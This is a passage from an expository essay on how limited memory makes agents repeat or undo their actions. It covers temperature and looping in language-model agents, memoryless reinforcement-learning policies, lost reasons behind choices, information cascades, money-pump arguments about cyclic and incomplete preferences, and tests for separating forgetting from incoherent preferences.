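Let r be the probability that it picks the failing act. It fails once with probability r, at least twice with probability r², and so on, so before it tries anything else it expects

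r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r)

failures. At r = 0.5 that is one failure, and at r = 0.9 it is nine. At r = 1 the failures never end. A deterministic agent whose situation looks unchanged after a failure has no way out, however obvious the alternative is to everyone else.

How much randomness is best depends on how likely the act is to work. Suppose that either A or B will open the door, that A is the right one with probability 0.9, and that the agent forgets each attempt. If it picks A with probability r, it expects (1 − r)/r failures when A is right and r/(1 − r) when B is right. The average,

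0.9 · (1 − r)/r + 0.1 · r/(1 − r),

is lowest when r/(1 − r) equals the square root of 0.9/0.1, which is 3. So the agent should pick A three quarters of the time, which is less often than A is right. It then expects 0.6 failures, compared with 0.1 for an agent that remembers. When B is the right act, it fails with A three times on average before it gets to B, and those repeats are part of the best policy.

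Language models have a setting, *temperature*, that controls r. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. At a temperature of 1, the program running the model samples in proportion to those probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the more likely pieces, and at zero (greedy decoding) the program always picks the most likely one. In a choice between two acts that each take one piece of text, halving the temperature squares the odds. If a failing act has probability 0.9 at temperature 1, its odds are 9 to 1. They rise to 81 to 1 at 0.5 and 6,561 to 1 at 0.25, and the expected number of failures rises from 9 to 81 to 6,561.

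The experiments fit this pattern. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) counted loops in agents built on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it word by word. In most loops, the agent repeated one action or alternated between two. Agents repeated themselves more at lower temperatures in 21 of 24 comparisons. However, on one set of simulated household tasks, one variant of the agent repeated itself less than another but completed fewer tasks.

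*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found the same effect in models that write out their working before they answer. Its explanation is that the next real step in a proof can be hard for a model to learn, while restating an earlier fact is easy, so the model gives restating too much probability. A higher temperature reduces looping, but the working stays much longer than necessary because the model still gives too little probability to the step that makes progress. The formula predicts this when r is high but below 1.

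These results are good evidence that determinism prolongs loops but much weaker evidence about forgetting, because a model can often still read what it has just done. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small language-model agents repeated calls they had just seen fail, and 31% of their failed actions were exact copies of one that had already failed in the same run. The paper limits one of its findings to greedy decoding, on the grounds that random sampling would supply variation that the context no longer provides.

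### A corridor without a sense of direction

An agent that moves on from a failed act can still undo its progress. Imagine a corridor of rooms with a closed room at one end and the exit ten steps away. The closed room has one door, and every other room has two identical doors. Once inside a two-door room, the agent can't tell which door it came in by. If it could, it would always take the other one and be out in ten steps.

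Since the doors look alike, the agent can do no better than pick one at random. From the closed room it takes one step to reach the next room. From any later room it goes forward half the time, and otherwise it steps back and has to make up the lost ground. If t is the average number of steps it needs to advance from one room, the average for the room after it, t′, satisfies

t′ = 1 + ½(t + t′), so t′ = t + 2.

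On average, the ten stages therefore take 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 steps, which add up to 100. The agent has to finish ten steps ahead of where it started, so on average it takes 55 steps forward and 45 back. A corridor twice as long takes 400 steps on average, 190 of them backward.

Nearly half of this agent's steps undo its own progress, although it only wants to get out. It could stop backtracking if it remembered just the door it last used, which would cut the average from 100 steps to ten. Even a faint cue, such as a draft that lets it pick the right door 60% of the time, would lower the average to about 38.

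### Memoryless policies

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, have long worked on agents like this. They usually describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the agent's act. The agent doesn't see the state itself, only an observation that several states may share. A *memoryless* policy sets the probability of each act based only on the current observation.

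For an agent limited to such policies, all moments with the same observation form one information set. The agent may pass through that set many times, so it can gain by randomizing, just as the driver can.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) how much reward an agent can lose this way. Their example amounts to a machine with two settings that look alike and two buttons, A and B. In each setting, pressing the right button earns a reward of 1 and moves the machine to the other setting, where the other button is right. Pressing the wrong button gives a reward of −1 and leaves the setting unchanged.

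Over 100 presses, an agent that could see the setting would earn 100. An agent that always presses A earns at most −98, because A works at most once and then fails every time. If the agent presses A with probability q, its long-run average per press is −(2q − 1)², so the best memoryless policy is to choose between A and B with a fair coin, which averages 0. Alternating between A and B earns at least 98, since only the first press can be wrong. But to alternate, the agent has to remember its last press or keep track of time. Raising the stakes on each press can make all these gaps arbitrarily large.

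The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) gives a more familiar case. A robot leaves an office to fetch something from the printer and often ends up in one of two stretches of hall that look the same, though the printer is in a different direction from each. With any fixed rule, the robot needs an infinite number of steps on average, because it can get stuck in the hall forever. The best memoryless policy sends it east with probability 2 − √2, about 0.59, and west otherwise. Irrational numbers in such a small example suggest that exact solutions are hard to find. Finding the best fixed rule is NP-hard, as Littman proved in 1994, and so is finding the best random one.

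In practice, having no memory hurts performance much more in some problems than in others. Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, tested a standard learning method on several of these problems. One was a 9-by-6 grid in which the agent sees only the eight squares around it. The best fixed memoryless policy takes a total of 416 steps to reach the goal once from each of 46 starting squares. An agent that always knows its position takes 404, which is about a quarter of a step less per trip.

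In a simulated office with unreliable sensors, a memoryless policy reached the goal within 251 steps in 77% of trials. The best memory-based policy from earlier work did so in 58.6%, though its median trip was shorter. The memory-based policies were approximate, so the comparison shows only that a good policy without memory can beat a poor one with it.

In another of their grids, which has 11 squares, the best fixed policy wastes many moves. The agent can see only whether there is a wall to its left or right, so three squares look the same to it. Moving east is dangerous in one of them because a square with a large penalty is next to it, so the best fixed policy moves north in all three. In the upper left corner, the agent therefore keeps walking into the wall. It gets out only because its moves sometimes go astray, and it slips east a tenth of the time. On average, it walks into the wall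 nine times before that happens, the same number of failures as for an agent that picks a failing act with probability 0.9.

Loch and Singh evaluated all 4,096 fixed memoryless policies for this grid, and none earned a reward of more than 0.024 per step. When they let the agent remember one previous observation, it earned 0.1124 per step, and remembering a second did not increase this.

Memoryless policies are still used because an agent that tracks its uncertainty about the state has to work with a probability for every state at every step. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) call memoryless policies a practical alternative in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*. They also explain that these policies are hard to improve because a change at one stage of the task affects which changes are worth making at the others.

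### Repeats that a better policy would avoid

To tell whether an agent that walks into a wall nine times is broken, we have to compare it with the best that an agent with the same memory could do, not with an onlooker who can see the whole grid.

A policy can't be judged by its repeats alone, because an agent can avoid repeating a step by never doing it. If the lamp agent pressed the button 40% of the time instead of 50%, it would undo its work in 16% of runs instead of 25%, but its average payoff would fall from 0.50 to 0.48. So a rate of repetition should count as unavoidable if every policy with the same memory that repeats less also has a lower average payoff, and as avoidable if some such policy has a higher one.

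An agent that always presses the button undoes its work in every run and earns 0, whereas with memory it would earn 1. Half of that shortfall comes from forgetting, since the best policy without memory earns 1/2, and the other half comes from the agent's choice of policy. With the double dose, an agent that always acts earns −2, which is 3 less than it would earn with memory. Forgetting accounts for 0.75 of this, and the other 2.25 comes from a policy the agent could have improved without remembering anything more.

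One can rarely tell from a single run which kind of repeat it contains. A lamp that goes on and off again looks the same whether the agent tosses a coin at each press or always presses. The two policies differ over many runs, because the coin-tosser sometimes never presses at all. A rough test of whether a policy is ideal is whether the ratio of misses to repeats is c² to 1, where c is the penalty for a repeat. Suppose an agent doubles a dose in 25% of runs and misses it in 25%. That would be ideal if the penalty were 1. If the penalty is actually 3, the agent should miss the dose nine times as often as it doubles it, and the average payoff of its present policy is zero.

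Finding one moment at which a different act would have been better doesn't show that the agent had a better policy available. Singh and colleagues give an example with two states that look the same to the agent, where A is best in one and B in the other. No memoryless policy is best from both states, so whatever the agent does, someone who can see the state will sometimes be able to call it a mistake.

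Whether repeating or undoing a step is the best policy also depends on what else the agent could have done. If a look carries a penalty of 0.1 and the lamp agent keeps tossing coins, its repeats are avoidable, because looking would raise its payoff from 0.50 to 0.81. In the corner of the grid, Loch and Singh's search rules out any better fixed policy, but it didn't cover randomized policies, so some of those nine collisions may be avoidable. If someone paints arrows on the corridor doors and an agent that can read them still takes 45 steps backward, its imperfect memory no longer justifies those steps.

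## Remembering what was done but not why

Unlike the lamp agent, which couldn't tell whether it had already pressed the button, an agent often knows what it did and has forgotten only why. A woman finds a signed contract in her desk and can't recall why she chose that firm. A language-model agent is in the same position if its context lists its earlier actions but no longer contains the reasoning behind them. Neither is absentminded, but moments that share a past choice and differ only in the reasons for it now fall into one information set.

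### A choice that has lost its evidence

Suppose a company's buyer chose supplier A over supplier B last year, when each was equally likely to be the better one. Half of her choices rest on a full trial, which identifies the better supplier 90% of the time, and half on a quick inspection, which does so 55% of the time. The file records only "A". She knows these rates, so she treats last year's choice as 72.5% reliable, the average of the two.

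A new report now favors B, and such reports are right 65% of the time. The old choice gives odds of about 2.64 to 1 for A, and the report gives odds of about 1.86 to 1 for B. Together they make A the better supplier with probability 59%, so she keeps A. The 59% already allows for the fact that the disagreement makes it a little more likely that last year's evidence was the quick inspection. If it was, then with full recall she would have compared 55% with 65% and switched to B.

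If the new report is 80% reliable, she switches. But if she based last year's choice on the full trial, she would have stayed with A had she remembered everything, since A is still the better supplier with probability 69%.

She follows the same rule in both cases, switching if the contrary evidence is more than 72.5% reliable, and her goal is always to have the better supplier. Yet she keeps some choices that were based on almost no evidence and reverses others that were well founded. No other rule would serve her better, because she can't apply one rule to the trials and another to the inspections.

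### Stable and changing environments

Hirshleifer and Welch (2002), in *An Economic Approach to the Psychology of Change*, model an individual or firm that remembers its previous actions but not the reasons for them. In a stable environment, this memory loss makes the agent more likely to follow its old policy than it would be with full recall, which they call inertia. In a volatile environment, it can make the agent less likely to follow that policy, which they call impulsiveness.

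*Institutional Memory, Inertia and Impulsiveness*, an earlier, undated paper by Welch and Hirshleifer, gives the reason. A manager knows what the firm has done but not why, perhaps because the people who decided have left. The manager can then infer the lost evidence only from past decisions, which are a good guide only if the environment is stable and the firm has followed the policy for a long time. In both papers the agent allows for its memory loss, so inertia and impulsiveness are the best responses available to it.

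Suppose there is a 20% chance that the buyer's two suppliers have changed places since last year, so that the worse one is now the better. Her old choice is now right with probability 0.8 · 0.725 + 0.2 · 0.275 = 63.5%, so the 65% report that she ignored before is enough to make her switch. If she remembered a full trial, she would still give that choice a 74% chance of being right and keep A.

| Situation | Switches with full recall | Switches without the reasons | Right choice with full recall | Right choice without the reasons |
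|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change since last year, 65% report | 24.3% | 0% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| No change since last year, 80% report | 23.5% | 36.5% | 85% | 80% |
| Suppliers changed places in a fifth of cases, 65% report | 24.6% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 65% |

The second row shows impulsiveness even though nothing has changed. This fits Welch and Hirshleifer's exception for recent policies, since the buyer has only one past choice to rely on.

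The new manager can infer more from a longer record. Suppose the firm gets one report a year, each right two thirds of the time. While its files last, it uses whichever supplier most reports have favored and tosses a coin if they are tied. Then it loses the files. If the firm had used A for one year, she can be 67% sure that A is better. If it had used A for five years without a break, she can be 84% sure, because A stayed in use after each new report. A new report that favors B and is right 75% of the time would therefore make her switch after one year of A, but not after five. In 29% of the five-year cases, the lost reports favored A by only one, and a manager who knew this would switch.

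Welch and Hirshleifer conclude that routines and norms should be more extensive and more effective in stable environments. They also expect managerial turnover and the quality of a firm's records to affect how often its policies change.

### Losing the reasons every year

If the firm loses its files every year instead of just once, each manager sees the earlier choices and one new report, much like a person who watches what others do without knowing what they know. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys the theory of that situation. In its basic example, people choose one after another, each with a private signal that later people can't see. Ann follows her signal. Bob follows his if it agrees with her choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both choose A, Carol chooses A whatever her own signal is. The next person therefore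 learns nothing from her choice, and everyone after her also chooses A regardless of their own signal, which is called an information cascade.

If reports are right two thirds of the time, two years of A make A the better supplier with probability 5/7, or 71%. A third report favoring B lowers this only to 56%, so the manager stays with A. In a third of such cases, the first two reports disagreed, and a manager who knew this would switch. From the third year on, managers choose A whatever the new report says, so further years of A add no evidence. After five years of A, the probability that A is better is still 71%, compared with 84% if each year's manager had the files. A manager who thinks the forgetting began later than it did will therefore put too much trust in a long run of A.

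Of these firms, 29% settle on the worse supplier, only slightly fewer than the 33% that would have chosen it on the first report alone. If they had kept the reports, they would all eventually have found the better supplier. Their habits are also fragile, as Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasize for cascades in general. A firm may ignore contrary reports for 20 years and then switch because of a single report that is 75% reliable.

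A lone agent can partly avoid this. People in a queue gain nothing by informing those behind them, but the firm's managers all work for the same firm. If each of the first five managers followed the new report, whatever earlier managers had chosen, the list of suppliers would show what every lost report recommended. Some of those choices would be worse than following precedent, but every later manager would benefit. Someone choosing a policy in advance would count that benefit, whereas a manager who looks only at this year's result would not.

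### What a past cost reveals

The price an agent paid can also be a clue to its forgotten reasons. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, use this to explain the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to let money already spent affect later decisions. In their model, an investor learns what a project is worth and what it costs to start. By the time the investor learns the cost of finishing it, they remember only the starting cost. A high starting cost suggests that the project looked valuable, so the investor is right to be more willing to finish a project that was expensive to start. The effect can reverse if high starting costs are a sign of low profits later.

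Unlike the driver, this investor has no reason to abandon the best plan along the way, because any change that raised the expected payoff from one stage onward would also raise the payoff of the whole plan. In Baliga and Ely's main model, investors know in advance that they will forget. In a variant, investors start projects expecting to finish them all and recognize their poor memory only at the second stage. These investors also finish expensive projects more often.

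Baliga and Ely tested the idea on 100 MBA students. Each project was worth 7 or 12, and starting it cost 1 or 6. The students decided whether to start each of 20 projects before they went back to finish any. The experimenters then reminded them of the cost they had paid and showed them two possible values, without saying which was the true one. Finishing cost 1 or 10.

A project worth 7 can at best break even if it costs 6 to start, so a student who paid 6 should infer that the project is worth 12 and pay 10 to finish it. A student who paid 1 would have started either kind of project, so the average value is 9.5, which doesn't justify paying 10.

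When finishing cost 10, students completed 43% of the projects on which they had spent 6 and 34% of those on which they had spent 1. This difference is in the predicted direction but could be due to chance. The stronger evidence comes from projects where both numbers were 12, so there was nothing to remember. Students should have finished all of these, but they finished 90% of those with a low starting cost and only 58% of those with a high one. Compared with this baseline, forgetting shifted the effect of a high starting cost by 41 percentage points. The experiment supports the direction of the theory much better than its size, since the theory predicts that students with no memory of the value would finish every project on which they had spent 6 and none on which they had spent 1.

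### Estimates that never settle

An agent may also keep its conclusions but remember them inexactly. *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2020) models an agent that sees one number each period and has to estimate the average of the process that generates the numbers. The agent sees the current number exactly but knows the past only through a noisy memory of its own previous state of mind. It uses the best rule for a memory of that quality, so it behaves as if it knows exactly how poor its memory is.

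In the simplest version, the numbers are independent draws around a fixed average. The agent recalls its last estimate multiplied by a factor λ between 0 and 1, plus random noise. It then moves this toward the new number by a fraction γ, which is larger when the agent is less certain. With perfect memory, λ is 1, γ shrinks toward zero and the agent eventually learns the average, but any limit on memory keeps γ above zero forever.

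Suppose the agent can carry one bit of information from each period to the next, and its initial uncertainty about the average equals the variability of a single number. Then λ is 3/4 and γ settles at 1/3. The latest number gets a weight of 1/3 in the agent's estimate, and each earlier number gets half the weight of the one after it. However many numbers the agent sees, it never becomes more certain than an agent with perfect memory would be after two.

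If this agent must choose between two acts according to whether the average is above some threshold, and the true average is close to that threshold, it will keep switching between the acts. Some switches will follow a recent high or low number, and others will come from noise in its memory. Two such agents that have seen identical numbers can also disagree. All of this can happen while the agents' goals and the process they are observing stay the same. If the agent instead saw all the past numbers together each time it made an estimate, the switching would die out.

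### Agents that don't know they forget

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2026), in *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, study an agent that, unlike those discussed so far, makes no allowance for what it has forgotten. It recalls a random sample of its past experiences and updates its beliefs as if nothing else had happened. A manager deciding whom to promote may recall episodes in which creativity mattered one week and episodes in which grit mattered the next. If the agent recalls three experiences on average, then about 5% of the time it recalls none, no matter how many it has had. Its choices therefore keep varying. In the long run, it behaves as if its tastes were redrawn each period, although only its memories change. If it recalls more experiences on average, its long-run behavior approaches that of an agent with perfect memory.

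This agent also learns nothing from its past choices. A buyer like that would give no weight to the "A" in the file, so any report better than a coin toss would make her switch. With 65% reports, she would choose the better supplier 65% of the time. Losing the reasons lowers her accuracy from 77.5% to 72.5%, and ignoring her past choice lowers it by the other 7.5 points. She could also make the opposite mistake and assume that she must have had good reasons. If she treats every old choice as 90% reliable, she will ignore an 80% report and be right 72.5% of the time instead of 80%.

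*Selective-Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) models an agent that remembers some kinds of experience more often than others but is unaware of this. The number of experiences it recalls keeps growing. If it were equally likely to remember every experience, forgetting would have no effect in the long run. But if it is more likely to recall doing a task well than doing it badly, it will underestimate how hard the task is and keep doing it too often. The same results hold for an agent that knows it forgets but wrongly thinks it forgets all experiences equally, and that draws no conclusions from its past actions.

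## How to tell forgetting from incoherent preferences

A firm that switches suppliers from A to B, then to C, then back to A may have lost its records before each switch. Or its managers may prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, even when they have all the records. The invoices would look the same in both cases. Only the circular preferences are incoherent, because no ranking of the three suppliers fits them.

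### Going round in circles with a full record

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives an example of such a cycle. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same he prefers the one with less sugar, so he prefers one lump to two and two to three. But he can tell one lump from three, and he has a sweet tooth, so he prefers three to one.

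Suppose he is alone with a machine that sells coffee at 10 cents a cup, and each of these preferences is worth more than 10 cents to him. He has a cup with one lump. He buys one with three because it tastes better, then one with two because it tastes the same and has less sugar, then one with one lump for the same reason. He is now 30 cents poorer, has one lump again, and still prefers three. Philosophers call this a money pump because they usually add a trader who profits from each swap, but the loop can happen without a trader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem that each choice in a series can seem to serve a person's concerns while the series as a whole does not.

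The drinker treated every purchase as if it were his last, but looking ahead is sometimes enough to keep him from paying to end up where he started. Suppose he knows that he will get exactly three offers: three lumps for his one, two lumps for the three, and one lump for the two, at a price. He can predict that he would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would lead him to pay for the one lump he began with. He would rather have three lumps for free than pay for one, so he accepts the first offer and refuses the second.

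Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The drinker has one lump and can pay 10 cents now to keep it and receive no more offers. If he doesn't pay, someone will offer him two lumps, and if he refuses those, three. He knows that he would take three lumps over one at the end. Refusing two lumps would therefore get him three, and he prefers two, so he would accept them. So he is choosing between one lump for 10 cents and two lumps for nothing, and he pays. He could have kept his one lump for free by refusing every offer, so he loses 10 cents even though he forgot nothing and predicted his later choices correctly.

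### When the agent can do without a memory

Now suppose the drinker has a coherent ranking, with three lumps above two and two above one, but no memory. He looks at his cup, buys a better one if the improvement is worth 10 cents to him, and stops once no better cup is worth the price. He may not know how he got his cup, but each cup he buys is better than the one it replaces, so he can't return to one he gave up.

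The same is true of any agent that can see the present state of the world, if that state fixes what each act leads to and what the results are worth. Two histories that end in the same state then call for the same act, and a record of which one happened adds nothing. Suppose also that each step has a cost and that nothing happens by chance. Under the best policy, the total the agent can still look forward to rises with every step, because the cost of that step is now behind it. So the agent never comes back to a state it has left. (Chance can throw it back, as when a robot slips.)

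A coherent agent needs its memory if something that matters is hidden, like a lamp in another room or a tablet already in the stomach, or if it cares about the past for its own sake. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows an agent to value the same plan differently after a traumatic history than after an elating one. Such an agent may have one consistent ranking of everything that could happen to it, yet be unable to apply that ranking without knowing what has happened.

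A coherent agent with a full record doesn't loop unless it ends up back where it was by chance or learns something that makes going back worthwhile. Without the record, it may loop if something that matters is hidden from it. The coffee drinker loops with or without the record, because he doesn't use his memory to choose.

The agent could try to use his record to stop, by resolving to refuse every offer and checking at each one that he was keeping to his plan. Gustafsson replies that if the agent still prefers three lumps when he refuses them, he is acting against his own preference. Gustafsson adds that if the agent changes his preferences to suit the plan, he no longer has the cyclic preferences that the argument was meant to make him give up. This second reply is hard to answer.

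Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that this amounts to having no memory, and that a person with cyclic tastes in pizza could simply refuse the trades. But an agent can satisfy the principle and remember everything, as long as it gives no weight to options that are gone. Its behavior then looks the same as that of an agent that has lost its history. An observer can tell the two agents apart only by restoring the history, because the agent that was ignoring it will carry on as before.

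### When the agent can't compare its options

In Bradley's puzzle in *Pick the sugar*, someone has to choose between a scuba diving holiday (A) and a safari (B) but can't compare them. She prefers A+, the scuba holiday with a free dinner, to A. If she thought A and B equally good, she would also prefer A+ to B, but she doesn't, because she can't compare B with either scuba holiday. Her preferences are *incomplete* but contain no cycle.

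She has A+, and she knows that a friend will offer her B for it and then A for B. Neither swap gives her something she likes less than what she has, so she may accept both. She then has the scuba holiday without the dinner, although she could have kept both.

If she remembers giving up A+, she can refuse A. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) proposes a general rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. The rule doesn't make her act against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer A to B. Thornley shows that it never makes an agent do so if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backward from them. Such an agent turns an option down only if it can still reach something that is no worse.

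If she has forgotten A+, she can't follow the rule. When she holds B and is offered A, she could just as well have started with B, in which case the swap is harmless. The two histories belong to the same information set, even though she should act differently in each.

She can also protect herself by refusing every swap that isn't a clear improvement, which only requires her to see what she has now. *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses incomplete preferences to explain both why people stick with the status quo and the sunk cost effect, which Baliga and Ely attribute to poor memory. But this kind of refusal can lose her a dinner too. If she starts with A and can get A+ only by way of B, she refuses B and never reaches A+. She can instead pick a ranking, say B above both scuba holidays, and always act on it. She then needs no record, but she behaves as if she could compare the holidays.

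She would not have lost the dinner if she had remembered A+ or had a complete ranking, so neither forgetting nor her preferences alone explains the loss.

Gustafsson denies that the memory should matter. By the time the agent chooses between A and B, A+ is gone, and having once had it is a sunk cost. On this view, her mistake was to give up A+ when she might later end up with A. Gustafsson then gives a case in which an agent who guards against such mistakes still loses. She has A and can pay a small fee to keep it. If she refuses, she can pay a larger fee to keep it. If she refuses again, she can take B, and if she turns that down too, she must choose between A and a slightly worse safari. She might choose the worse safari at the end, so she would take B when she could. She can't compare B with paying the larger fee for A, so she might pay the larger fee. To avoid that risk, she pays the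 small fee, although she could have kept A for free by refusing every offer and choosing A at the end.

An agent that follows Thornley's rule would never pay the larger fee after refusing the small one, or take the worse safari after refusing B. Gustafsson and Thornley are partly asking different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems must end up maximizing expected utility to avoid such losses. The rule is a good answer to Thornley's question, because a designer can build it in whether or not rationality requires it.

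Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a similar rule formally. The agent rules out any currently acceptable plan that was worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that, under stated conditions, this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about events. One worry is that the rule gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences until it acts on a complete ranking. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Petersen also proves a limit on how many gaps can be filled for agents that meet options they had never considered.

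Both rules depend on what was available earlier, so a forgetful agent may be unable to apply them. Thornley adds that if an agent doesn't know which offers are coming, or can't reason back from them, a loss doesn't necessarily mean its preferences are defective. The same should apply to an agent that has forgotten which offers it refused.

### Why behavior alone can't settle the question

The agent with two chances to do a step once should act with probability 1/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a repeat. Acting with probability 0.3 is optimal if c is about 2.33, and acting with probability 0.8 is optimal if c is 0.25, so anyone who is free to choose c can justify any probability above zero.

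Tewolde and colleagues' method of turning polynomials into decision problems makes this much more general. For any policy the agent follows, one can write down a polynomial that is highest at that policy, such as minus the squared distance from it. The method turns this polynomial into a tree, with payoffs and information sets, in which the policy is the best one available. So the claim that an agent is doing its best, given what it wants and what it forgets, rules out almost nothing until someone specifies both.

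An observer who is free to choose which preferences to attribute to an agent can explain away a cycle. Gustafsson points out that any violation disappears if the outcomes are described finely enough. If one lump of sugar after three is a different outcome from one lump at the start, the coffee drinker may just like variety. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as the same if it would be irrational to care about the difference. This works only for people who agree on what it is irrational to care about.

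A more practical restriction is to assign value only to the final state of the world and subtract a fixed penalty for each step. Piccione and Rubinstein's model is looser because it assigns payoffs to complete histories, so two runs that both leave the lamp on can have different payoffs. Under the stricter rule, a loop has no value in itself. Suppose an agent with a full record of its history goes through a loop in a world without chance and learns nothing on the way. It could have reached the same final state in fewer steps by skipping the loop, so its behavior isn't optimal under any values of this kind. The same is true of an agent with no memory if the state is fully visible.

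The information sets need restricting too. They should be based on the information the agent had at each choice, and the agent's values should stay the same from run to run. Even these restrictions don't suit every agent, since someone who walks round the park and ends up at home has not wasted the trip. So the values have to be established from outside evidence, such as the agent's instructions, before its reversals are counted.

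### Four tests

Putting an agent back at the same moment with a different memory helps tell the two apart. This is easy with many programs but nearly impossible with people, for whom the closest substitute is a reminder. Fudenberg and colleagues cite evidence that reminders of past experiences can get people to go to the gym more often, especially those who otherwise seldom go.

Suppose a scheduling assistant moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday because a colleague is away on Tuesday. Later it has no record of this. It sees a meeting on Thursday, knows that the team normally meets on Tuesday, and moves it back. To find out why, an experimenter returns the assistant to the moment just before the reversal, with the calendar as it was then, and runs it many times under each of the following conditions.

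The experimenter starts by restoring the whole missing record. If forgetting caused the reversal, the assistant should leave the meeting where it is. If it has cyclic preferences over the days, it should usually keep moving the meeting. A control condition should add unrelated text of the same length, in case extra text alone changes the assistant's behavior. This test is better at ruling out forgetting than at proving coherence, because an assistant with cyclic preferences might notice from the record that it keeps returning to the same days and stop.

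Next, the experimenter tells the assistant that it moved the meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, but not why. This should prevent a repeat if the assistant only lacked the knowledge that it had already acted. It prevents a reversal only if the assistant infers that it probably had a good reason, much as Baliga and Ely's investor infers a project's value from what it cost to start. An agent with incomplete preferences that follows Thornley's rule also needs only the fact of its earlier choice, provided that fact includes what the agent gave up.

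Then the experimenter gives the assistant only the reason for the earlier move, that the colleague is away on Tuesday, and doesn't mention the move itself. An assistant that had forgotten why it moved the meeting should now keep it on Thursday. But the reason doesn't help an agent that has forgotten whether it acted. If someone reminds the man with the tablet bottle why he needs his medicine, he still won't know whether he has taken it, and he may be more likely to take another tablet.

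Finally, the experimenter puts all the relevant information about the options into one input and asks the agent to choose between each pair: Tuesday or Wednesday, Wednesday or Thursday, Thursday or Tuesday. The information has to be the same for each question, because otherwise an apparent cycle may only reflect differences in what the agent was told. The experimenter should also ask each question in both orders, and many times, because an agent that tosses a coin for each of the three pairs produces a cycle a quarter of the time.

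To find incomplete preferences, the experimenter can improve one option slightly and see whether that settles the choice. Letting the agent decline to choose also helps. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which subjects could pick several options from a menu and, in some treatments, could decline to choose. Models of stable preferences, allowing for ties and gaps, explained nearly 60% of the subjects well. They did not explain the rest well, so a few odd answers are weak evidence that an agent's preferences are cyclic.

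| Explanation | Whole record restored | Only the fact | Only the reason | Pairwise choices with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot that it had acted | Stops repeating | Stops repeating | Little change | One ranking |
| Forgot why it had acted | Stops reversing | Stops if it trusts its earlier choice | Stops reversing | One ranking |
| Incomplete preferences, with Thornley's rule | Refuses what is worse than something it gave up | Does the same | Little change | A small improvement doesn't settle the choice |
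| Cyclic preferences | Continues, unless it notices the loop | Continues, unless it notices the loop | Continues | A cycle |

A poor policy can produce the same results as several of these rows. An assistant that always restores the usual meeting day, whatever the record contains, will fail the first three tests but still give a consistent ranking in the fourth. Similarly, a bettor whose beliefs don't match its decision rule can lose money even if its preferences are coherent.

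### Dividing up the undone work

Often more than one explanation is true, so it helps to estimate how much of the undone work each accounts for. In the lamp example, the agent has two chances to press and can't see the lamp. In 1,000 runs (the numbers are invented), it turns the lamp on and off again in 490, never presses in 90, and leaves the lamp on in 420. An agent that presses 70% of the time would produce these counts. With the full record restored, the same agent undoes its work in only 40 of 1,000 runs.

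Those 40 reversals still happen with full memory. The other 450 disappear when the agent has its record, but the memory limit accounts for only 250 of them, because the best policy without memory undoes its work in 25% of runs. The agent could have avoided the remaining 200 by pressing less often. This division assumes that the 40 runs that go wrong with the record would also have gone wrong without it, and it defines the best policy as the one with the highest payoff, not the fewest reversals.

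A three-way preference cycle can't explain the 40, because a lamp has only two states. If the agent chooses "on" every time someone shows it all the facts and asks, the 40 are probably slips in carrying out what it wants. If it sometimes chooses "off", its goal may not be the one the experimenter assumed.

The division changes if the agent could have looked at the lamp, where success gives a reward of 1 and looking reduces the reward by 0.1. Under the best policy, the agent then never presses without looking first, so it never undoes its work.

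| Part of the undone work | Runs if the agent can't look | Runs if it could have looked |
|---|---|---|
| Forced by the memory limit | 250 | 0 |
| Due to a poor policy | 200 | 450 |
| Survives full memory | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 490 | 490 |

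## How language-model agents lose their history

A language-model agent forgets its history because much of the transcript stops reaching the model. The program that calls the model usually saves the whole transcript, so an experimenter can restore what the agent has forgotten.

### The loop

Tirmazi and colleagues, whose main example is OpenAI's coding agent Codex, say that nearly all popular agents run the same loop. The program starts a record with fixed instructions and a list of tools, such as running a command or editing a file, and adds the user's message. It then shortens the record if necessary, sends it to the model, adds the model's reply, runs any tools the reply calls and adds their results. It repeats these steps until a reply calls no tools, then shows that reply to the user and waits.

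Suppose a user requests a fix for an error in some code. The model sends commands to read the file, patch the faulty line and run the tests. The tests print so much that the record becomes too long, so the program shortens it before calling the model again. If the program keeps the test results but drops the patch, the record may no longer show that a fix has been tried. Dropping the results instead may remove the evidence that the fix failed.

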